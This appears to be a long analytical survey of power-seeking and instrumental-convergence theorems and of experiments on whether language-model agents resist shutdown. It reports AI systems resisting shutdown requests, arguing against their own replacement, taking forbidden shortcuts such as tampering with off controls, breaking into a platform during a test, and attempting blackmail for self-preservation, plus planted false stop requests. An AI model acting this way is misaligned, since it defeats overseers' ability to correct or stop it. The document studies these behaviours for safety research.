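Tarsney's agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes, rather than collecting rewards that add up over time. Each plan gives it a **lottery**, a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes.

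Tarsney then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for a random agent choosing between two positions, one more powerful than the other. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Which grade holds depends on how "more powerful" is defined.

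| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest grade proved |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | Strict |

Relabelling means exchanging outcomes, as in the swap argument. Survival roughly fits the first row, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and a surviving agent could get about the same lottery by doing nothing. Money or computing power fits the second row if it improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

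Gallow has objected that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, power is useful by definition and the thesis is uninteresting. Tarsney agrees that the proofs for the first two rows are elementary, but replies that they have a consequence worth knowing. If a position is more powerful in the sense of the second row, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk to get it.

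Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the comparisons in the first two rows rarely apply. Relabelling makes more positions comparable, but none of the four comparisons ranks every pair, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can fill this gap. In an example with three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely, while a second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please, finding two outcomes perfect and one worthless, does better in the first position because it can rule out the worthless outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that is hard to please, finding one outcome perfect and two worthless, does better in the second because it has a better chance of the perfect outcome, 3/5 rather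 than 1/2. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position most agents would choose.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no position is better for any agent. Coming close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, unless they can expect to do very well without it or would sacrifice a great deal by seeking it. If future AI systems live in a world of many competing powers, where none can hope to gain that much power, he thinks we may learn "relatively little" from the thesis about what they will do. The prediction is therefore strongest for agents already close to dominance, and applying it to future AI systems requires a forecast of their capabilities, which his theorems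 don't provide.

An agent can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that each would go along with whatever another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Their power conflicts only if they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering other agents is a convergent goal.

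### Whether the human examples carry the inference

The theorems do not depend on the examples of money and the restrained person. Turner and colleagues stipulate what POWER means, and they could have introduced it with the example of a television instead.

To conclude that an agent that keeps its options open will dominate people, we must also assume that people lose what the agent gains. This assumption can fail, since an operator loses nothing when a robot that shares her values gains power. But it can also be supported without appealing to human nature. The same tonne of steel can't be in two machines at once, so if an agent's goal can always use more steel and people want steel too, they will compete for it. For a particular system, engineers can check which resources it shares with people, who can switch it off, and whether it could stop them. They can then use a model with several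 agents to work out who loses what.

For a hypothetical future machine, people have usually settled none of this. They know that it would keep its options open, they call that power, and they remember that people with a great deal of money and freedom often control others. The inference to power over people therefore rests on the human cases. It depends on assuming rivalry, and the only support for that assumption is a resemblance to contests between people, so the assumption is a relocated analogy. The physical scarcity of resources can replace part of the analogy, but it doesn't determine how much an agent would want, or whether the agent would get more by fighting people than by working with them.

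## The theorem about trained agents

A machine competes with people for steel only if it has a use for steel, which depends on its training. Engineers pick a reward function and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. Nobody writes a goal into the network. Turner now thinks that his theorems misrepresented this process. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly address the problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, with a theorem about the goals consistent with an agent's training.

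### What reward does to a network

Turner set out his criticism in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. It mainly concerns policy gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms. The program tries an action, gets a number, and changes its neural network so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely in similar situations. The network doesn't have to represent the number anywhere, or favour outcomes in which the number is high.

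Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising trash and moving its arm. Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward. It could then seize the button, but Turner sees no reason to expect this, because nothing in its training has strengthened computations aimed at the button.

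One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that want reward.

This argument doesn't rely on any likeness to people, but others in the essay do, including a comparison with someone who eats pizza and learns from the pleasure. Turner also says the best remaining evidence on the other side comes from people, since some care about reward for its own sake and people probably learn in a somewhat similar way.

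### What Turner still defends

In May 2023 Turner added a note to one of the posts in which he had explained the theorems. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. Elsewhere he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent researching power-seeking and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. He also returned to the discussion about spherical cows and conceded that his critic had been right that thinking about optimal policies was misguided.

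He has not withdrawn the mathematics. He still thinks the theorems are interesting as results about a machine that has its own preferences and plans with its own model of the world. He considers the 2022 paper better than the 2021 one because it might apply to realistic agents. He still expects agents that pursue goals to show instrumental convergence, but he no longer thinks these theorems are a good reason to expect it of trained networks.

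### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar grant that training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not a random pick from all reward functions. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. They call a reward function training-compatible if everything the agent did in the visited states was optimal under it.

The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

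The theorem puts the agent in a new state, where one action leads with certainty to shutdown. The other actions lead to further states, none of which occurred in training. Some of these are states the agent can return to again and again. For each of them, let V be the expected number of visits, with γ discounting later ones. If the agent can step straight into a state and stay there, V is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

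which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Each extra step on the way multiplies V by γ, so at γ = 0.9 a resting place has V above 1 if it is at most 22 steps away. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 459 steps.

Now take a training-compatible goal under which shutdown is optimal. Let T be the reward for shutdown and R the reward for a revisitable state with V above 1. Krakovna and Kramar assume that shutdown pays its reward only once. Because shutdown is optimal,

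T ≥ V × R

and so T is larger than R. (The proof overlooks the case where every reward in reach is zero, which leaves a tie.) Exchange the two rewards. Returning to the other state is now worth at least V × T, while shutdown is worth only R, so the agent avoids shutdown.

The exchange changes only the rewards of unvisited states, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal fits the training as well as the old one. With n revisitable states, there are n such exchanges, each putting the large reward T on a different state. Turner and Tadepalli's counting proof for retargetable procedures then implies that for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n goals favour avoiding it. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), or at least 90% with nine revisitable states.

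Unlike the 2021 theorems, this proof doesn't need an exact match between two sets of options. The proof still holds if a ghost moves at random or a loop has the wrong length, as long as the agent can be sure of reaching a state and returning to it. For example, a state that the agent enters immediately and then revisits every tenth step has a V of about 10.5 at γ = 0.99.

### Six assumptions and a gap

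Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible ones.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

*The Veto Variable* describes the result as moving the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility "rather than discharging it". But the proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a situation it has never been in.

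The step that keeps the new goal training-compatible also needs an unlisted assumption that the agent can't reach the new state from the training states. The sixth assumption only rules out returning from the new state to the training states. Suppose that in training the agent always turned left and received a reward of 1 at every step, and that turning right, which it never tried, leads to the new state. Under one goal, shutdown gives a reward of 10 once and a resting place beyond the new state gives none. With γ = 0.99, turning left is worth 99 in total and turning right at most 9.8, so this goal is training-compatible. After the exchange, the resting place gives a reward of 10 at every step, and turning right is worth about 980. An agent with the exchanged goal would have turned right in training, so that goal isn't training-compatible. CoinRun avoids this problem because the level fixes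 the coin's position before the agent moves.

### What being switched off is worth

In the 2021 paper, a terminal state gives its reward forever, whereas here shutdown gives a reward once and then nothing. This difference can change the result. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either shut down or move to one of three places and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four states. The table shows in how many of them the agent avoids shutdown.

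| Values to assign | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown pays for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

In the second row, the best resting place carries a penalty of 1 at every step, or 10 in total. Shutdown carries a penalty of at most 4, and no further penalties follow.

Subtracting 5 from every value in the first row gives the values in the second. If the agent receives a reward for shutdown at every step forever, subtracting the same number from every reward never changes what it does. If it receives that reward only once, the subtraction can matter, because the agent gets zero while it is off. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is below zero. Together, the two assumptions mean that after the first moment, being off is as bad as the worst state the agent could be in. Much of the agent's reason to stay on comes from this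 rather than from the count of goals.

In a later paper, *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) discuss the opposite case. In a 2016 model, every reward is negative except at death, where it is zero, so an optimal agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. Engineers often use rewards like these, giving an agent a small penalty for every step so that it finishes quickly.

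The convention of rewarding shutdown only once can also produce the resistance that designers were trying to prevent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a person who wants the agent to shut down, and an agent whose learned reward function rewards steps towards a goal as if they were the goal. The agent gets some reward for approaching shutdown, so it may stay on to keep collecting it. Suppose standing beside the off switch earns a reward of 0.5 per step and shutdown earns 1. At γ = 0.9, lingering is worth five times as much as shutting down if the shutdown reward is given once, but half as much if it is given at every step from then on.

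Anyone can look up what happens to the training signal when an episode ends, and often the rewards stop. But in the theorem, the rewards stand for what the agent has learned to want, and an agent might rank being switched off with the job done above many states in which it is running. If the only reason to score being off as zero is that death ends everything for us, then the analogy with humans has moved into the scoring convention. Tarsney lists the assumption that rewards add up over time among the limitations of the earlier theorems. His own model avoids the question of how often shutdown is rewarded, because it assigns utility only to final outcomes.

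### Drawing a goal from an infinite set

Even with finitely many states, there are infinitely many ways to assign rewards to them, so "uniformly drawn" needs a definition. If rewards can be any number from zero upwards, no uniform distribution exists, because every interval of length one would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, never to one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't settle this. He suggests capping the rewards and rounding them, which leaves finitely many possible assignments.

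Someone then has to choose the range of possible rewards. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either shut down and receive a single reward, or stay in one other state forever and receive a reward at every step. If both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 95%. The probability falls to 50% if they are uniform between −1 and 1, and to 5% if they are uniform between −1 and 0. Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions allow only the first range, although the other two distributions are just as uniform.

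For nonnegative values, the theorem doesn't need goals to be uniformly distributed. It is enough that swapping the values of shutdown and a revisitable state never changes a goal's probability. So an agent must be as likely to value shutdown at 10 and a charging dock at 3 as the reverse, whatever it experienced in training. This is a definite claim about how training generalises, and experiments can provide evidence against it.

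### The mouse and the cheese

Turner thinks experiments already have. In an online discussion of the theorem, he pointed to a network that researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

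A random training-compatible goal would hardly ever lead to this behaviour. Most such goals assign arbitrary values to unfamiliar positions, and one might reward only the bottom left square. Turner instead expected the network to pursue obvious things that had coincided with reward, and he predicted the behaviour before seeing it. He concluded that the random-goal assumption already fails for known trained policies, so a result that depends on it gives little reason to expect real policies to seek power.

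Krakovna accepted that learning a training-compatible goal is a strong assumption and said that the result was not about language models. But she thought Turner had missed the point of the theorem. She said that the set of compatible goals can't predict in general what a network will do in a new place, but can still predict a tendency to seek power. She regarded a liking for cheese or corners as a training-compatible goal in a broad sense, and expected it to lead to power-seeking too. Turner had admitted that his rival account was informal, but said it is "better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong". Krakovna answered that it was hard to tell whether he was right, because he used words like "motivations" without defining them. He replied that his prediction about the mouse could still be checked.

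Another commenter defended the theorem on a different point. He said a policy can be optimal for a reward function without containing a representation of it, just as a ball has momentum however it is labelled. Turner agreed that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour afterwards, but he was asking which assumption predicts the behaviour beforehand.

By the end, Turner agreed that power-seeking follows from the assumptions and denied only that the assumptions are probable. Krakovna may still be right about the mouse, since it can't reach cheese or a corner while it's switched off. But this reasoning starts from the particular things the mouse has learned to want. It resembles Turner and colleagues' argument from making coffee and cleaning rooms, and it doesn't support the figure of 90%.

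### A snake nobody is watching

Thorstad calls the random-goal assumption Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward and tests it with an example. You come across an unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. You have never been in this situation, but you know that stealing is wrong, so you walk away, and adding more bad options hardly changes that. Under the assumption, however, a goal that favours walking away is no more likely than the corresponding goal that favours theft, and each added option makes walking away less likely.

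The story is about a person, but Thorstad also cites studies of language models. These models learn to represent general features of situations, such as theft, and use them in cases they haven't seen. He argues that an agent could likewise learn that shutdown requests should be honoured. This evidence shows that training constrains behaviour in new situations, so the equal weights are wrong, but it doesn't show in which direction they are wrong for shutdown. An agent that has learned to work around whatever interrupts its task could generalise that lesson too. Thorstad grants that it may be fair to worry that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests.

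Thorstad also discusses a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which doesn't count goals. Thornley's agent can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. If the agent satisfies some standard conditions on preference and doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, it will prevent the press whenever it prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed.

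Thorstad objects that nobody has asked this agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still stop when asked, either because it cares what people want or because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley's theorem avoids the problem of weighting goals, but someone still has to show that trained agents would prefer to keep running even after being asked to stop.

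### Counting functions and counting networks

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope generalise the complaint. They are answering an argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, meaning systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. The argument is that many goals would lead a system to scheme and only a few would make it honest, so training will more likely produce a schemer.

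Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 sums. There are 100 million such sums, with 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 right and answer the rest in any way at all is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions are wrong almost everywhere else. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but it learned to add.

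Networks can learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and found that these networks were close to the good ones. Ordinary training still avoids them. Turner has come to a similar view, and calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

The best answer to Belrose and Pope is that they counted functions when they should have counted parameter settings. Training sets a network's numerical parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. In a toy network with 20 on-off switches, a function that requires particular positions for three switches can be produced by 2¹⁷, or 131,072, settings, while a function that requires particular positions for all 20 can be produced by only one. Counting settings therefore favours functions that need little specification,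 which fits the observation that networks generalise. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is never sound, but he thinks instrumental convergence still gives meaningful evidence of danger if people count algorithms instead. Belrose replied that whether more settings lead to scheming is then an empirical question, and that nobody had done the count.

The arithmetic example also doesn't address what happens when two simple goals fit the training equally well. New sums resemble the old ones, so a network that has learned to add gets both right. CoinRun's agent also played new levels well as long as the coin was at the end, but this success couldn't show whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Belrose and Pope have a good case against equal weights, but they haven't shown that training picks the intended goal in such cases.

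They also argue against the idea that a network contains a goal separate from the rest of it. They describe a hospital planner that gets several operation plans from a language model and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. Its explicit objective is to avoid lawsuits. But if it searched through more and more plans, they expect it would find ones that fool the rating program, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than a scheme to blackmail the management. If they are right, even finding an objective inside a machine wouldn't be enough to predict how it will behave.

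### Theorems about the training process

More recent work models training directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a shift between training and use with two numbers: α, the proportion of training levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, and β, the larger proportion of levels in use that do so. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1. Suppose each level is worth 1, and an agent that follows the proxy earns 0 on levels that distinguish the goals and 1 on the rest. With α = 0.01 it earns 0.99 on average in training, and with β = 0.95 it earns 0.05 on average in use. So an agent can be nearly optimal in training and still have learned the wrong goal, and this argument doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random.

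Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, go further and derive which policies an idealised learner will favour. The learner starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and updates it as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of approximately

n × regret + λ × log n

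Regret is the average reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. The number λ measures complexity. It is low when many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well, so it is a precise version of the count over settings.

The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. If a simple policy has 0.1 more regret per episode than a complex one but its λ is lower by 5, the learner prefers the simple policy until about 280 episodes and then switches to the complex one.

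Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with an ordinary algorithm to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent just moved up and left. Then it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose. If training stops at the second stage, the agent isn't optimal for its training reward, so that reward isn't among its training-compatible goals.

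The formula also bears on Krakovna and Kramar's equal weights. If two kinds of policy do equally well in training, the formula distinguishes them only by λ. To a first approximation, a difference of one half in λ after a million episodes makes the simpler kind 1,000 times as likely. If nine ways of resisting shutdown each had a λ higher by one half than accepting it, they would together have less than 1% of the weight of accepting it. If resisting were the simpler kind, the odds would favour it just as heavily. Nobody can tell which is simpler without estimating λ for both. The cheese experiment supports the theory's account of the order in which policies appear, but only in one small environment, and it did not involve shutdown.

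### Small changes after training

Krakovna and Kramar study an agent that enters a world that shares no reachable state with its training environment. Gunter and colleagues ask what happens when the world changes only slightly. They define certain inescapable states, such as being switched off, as safe, and start from an agent known to reach one.

Their first theorem is about nearly optimal policies. Suppose every policy within ε of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead". Environments are similar if they have similar rewards and ways of moving between states. Splitting one state into two that behave almost identically counts as a small change in this theorem, whereas in the counting theorems it can alter the majority.

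An agent plays dead when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. The change to the environment can be arbitrarily small. If such a state gives slightly more reward than real shutdown, an optimal agent may stay there and never reach the safe state.

The second theorem covers language models. A state is the numerical representation of a text, an action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model. Gunter and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs move away from those used in testing. They don't need a reward function, so they don't have to decide which goals to count. But an agent can meet their definition of safety even if it resists for a while before shutting down, or doesn't stop when someone asks. The guarantee also depends on somebody having already established the shutdown behaviour of a particular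 model.

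## What experiments on trained systems show

Only experiments can establish how a particular system behaves when someone tries to shut it down. Since 2025 researchers have run many, mostly on language models. Most give the system one task and interrupt it, so few test the theorems, which are about how behaviour varies across many goals.

### A direct test

A direct test would keep the environment fixed and change the reward. In the candy environment, this could mean training one agent on each of the 120 variants and counting how many wait. If the agents were far-sighted and learned perfectly, 80 would wait, and the result would only confirm that the training had worked. The test would be informative in an environment large enough for agents to miss some outcomes. There, they might behave like optimal agents, or like the DQN agent that stayed in the first room whatever the items were worth.

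A similar experiment could test Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about training-compatible goals. The experimenter would train 100 agents on the same reward from different random starting points, then put each in an unfamiliar place with an off switch and nine states it can revisit. If the theorem's assumptions hold, about 90 or more agents should avoid shutdown, give or take about three by chance. If only about 50 do, at least one assumption is wrong.

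None of the closest experiments in small simulated worlds permuted a reward function and counted what the trained agents did. *The Veto Variable* cites POWERplay, software that Edouard Harris released in 2022 to measure incentives to seek power in grid worlds, including some with several agents. Measuring the strength of an incentive is different from counting what trained agents do. Yang and colleagues trained their assistants on two objectives, and Elliott and colleagues trained their cheese-finding agent on one reward.

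Retraining a large language model for every variant of the reward would cost far too much, but a goal stated in the prompt can substitute for the reward. A tester could give one model a hundred different goals, including some that shutdown would help achieve, and count how often it resists being shut down.

### Three explanations of resistance

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 critique of research on AI scheming, points out that researchers use refusal to shut down as a proxy for power-seeking. Whether it is a good proxy depends on why the system refuses.

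One explanation for why a system resists shutdown is option-keeping. Staying on serves most goals, so a system will tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal is. Another is task persistence, where the system resists because shutdown would stop it from finishing the job someone has just given it. The third is imitation. Language models learn by predicting human writing, so a model may respond as a person would, or as a machine would in a story.

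Option-keeping and task persistence can involve the same reasoning. Russell's coffee robot disables the person because that helps it fetch coffee, and a robot with another job might do the same. An experimenter can tell the two apart by removing the job. A system with lasting goals of its own still has a reason to stay on when the job is finished, but a system whose only goal is to finish the job does not. An experimenter can test whether a model is imitating its training text by changing that text and keeping everything else the same.

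### The maths problems

Thorstad describes the best-known test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

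When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when they gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad isn't surprised by the high initial rates, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The later figures are also consistent with the models trying to finish the task. If o3 had strongly valued continuing to run for its own purposes, one added sentence probably wouldn't have removed nearly all its resistance.

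Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. Under their stricter standard, Gemini complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, so even trying to submit answers early counted as non-compliance. It complied 7% of the time without a warning and 84% when the instructions mentioned a possible shutdown and told it to comply. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials. This puts non-compliance in this exact setting below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

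The researchers then tried to provoke a survival drive in Gemini by telling it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, but it again complied every time. Thorstad treats this warning as giving the models a reason for the shutdown, but the researchers meant it to give Gemini a stronger incentive to resist. The same two sets of instructions removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials.

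The control experiment best distinguishes between the explanations. It returned to the original instructions but requested shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. So in this setting, the experiment found no sign of a tendency to keep running after the task was done.

Gemini may also have taken the shutdown notice to be part of the challenge. It considered this possibility in its written reasoning in a third of the non-compliant trials without a warning and in 89% of those with one, though there were fewer non-compliant trials with the warning. In the discussion under the post, a team member compared this to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it safely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the set-up has too many confounding factors to measure a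 preference for survival, though Gemini may have a mild one.

A commenter replied that the researchers had missed the point. A model might infer that staying on helps with its task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might be useful. The commenter also thought that a system could be dangerous without a lasting goal, because each time someone started it with a new goal, it could infer that staying on would help. One of the researchers answered that if people can set the goal in the prompt, they can also set limits there that take priority over the goal.

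The commenter's view that each new prompt supplies another goal is close to the theorems. But the maths test can't support this view, because every trial used the same kind of task.

### Interruptions during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more varied work. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing software tasks, then logged the model's next response. They used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

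The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bug-fixing tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers (SWE-chat). In other runs, the researchers removed the signature check, or hid a false request to stop in a file or search result that the agent read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
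|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of what looks like resistance therefore seems to come from uncertainty about whom to obey. Anthropic's Fable 5 kept working in 23% of tests when it couldn't verify the request to stop, and in almost none when it could. Gemini usually stopped in response to a line in a data file, which would also be unlikely if it put great weight on staying on.

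Doubts about authority don't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. About 18% of the failures were mild, in that the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The reasons the models gave were often about the task. For example, a budget warning also told Kimi to stop at once, but Kimi treated it as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the bug-fixing tasks, though, the models gave no reason in about half the failures, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

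Two patterns support task persistence as an explanation. Failures to comply were least common when the message said that the task had been cancelled, which left nothing to finish. That message, unlike the other five, didn't tell the agent to stop, so the lower rate may have another cause. On the bug-fixing tasks, the failure rate also rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, when more responses mentioned that the work was almost done. Option-keeping doesn't obviously explain this rise. But on the command-line tasks, failures were most common around the middle and fell towards the end.

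Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only whether agents obey a request once it arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. In the theorems, avoiding shutdown includes steering away from it many steps in advance, so low failure rates in these tests don't show that a system lacks the tendency the theorems describe. The tests also covered only goals given in the prompt, and a system might resist more for a goal it acquired in training.

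### When breaking a rule is useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested directly whether models break rules because it is useful. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget without approval or interfering with the controls that would switch off a machine. They ran each task in eight versions, three times per model. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

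When the shortcut was forbidden, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 if it could not succeed. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points, to almost nothing. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding language about existential stakes did not increase use of the shortcut.

The models' choices therefore depended on what the shortcut could achieve, as both option-keeping and task persistence predict. A model that was just acting out a familiar story should have responded more to the dramatic language. But the results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, while two Gemini models did so in about 17% of runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases. A theorem about the structure of an environment can't explain why models behave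 so differently in the same one, so the explanation must involve the models, including how their developers trained them.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that showing an action was useful for a task doesn't establish that systems with different final goals would converge on it. When they reviewed the runs, they found that the models had usually tried the official route first and linked the shortcut to their assigned task.

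Assigned goals also had a large effect in *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for covert misbehaviour. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate of misbehaviour to between 74% and 81% in four older models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the group, which doesn't fit a simple drive to survive.

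### Evidence for imitation

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

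This is the most direct evidence for imitation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the behaviour change. The theorems give no reason to expect that text about AI in a system's training data would affect its behaviour. But these models were small by current standards, and the scores covered misaligned behaviour in general, so the size of the effect on shutdown resistance in the largest models is unknown.

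In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked at how models argue about being replaced. They described an AI system in use and a slightly better one that might replace it, then asked the model whether to switch, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. They counted a model as biased if it argued for keeping the current system in the first role and for replacing it in the second, although the test scores were the same in both cases.

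Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. But in a later test it also agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores, so a low rate may reflect deference rather than good judgement.

The bias followed a role that the researchers had just assigned, and neither answer affected whether the real model would keep running. This looks more like how a person in that role might argue than like a calculation about survival. Giving models more room to reason also reduced the bias, from 86% to 42% in Qwen3-8B, although more reasoning might be expected to help a system discover that survival is useful. However, longer reasoning can also help a model notice that it is being tested. When the researchers told the reasoning version of a larger Qwen model that it was in an evaluation, its rate of bias fell from 33% to 20%.

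Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the same model's rate to 17%. This could reflect imitation of people, who often prefer a successor from their own side, or instrumental reasoning, since a similar successor would probably carry on the same work.

Task persistence is least able to explain the results of a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Models read fictional company emails and learned that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Most of the models tried blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement had the same goals. Some wrote "Self-preservation is critical", and others invented rules that permitted blackmail. Imitation is a plausible explanation, because the emails read like the plot of a thriller. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including poor reasoning and doubt that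 the scenario was real.

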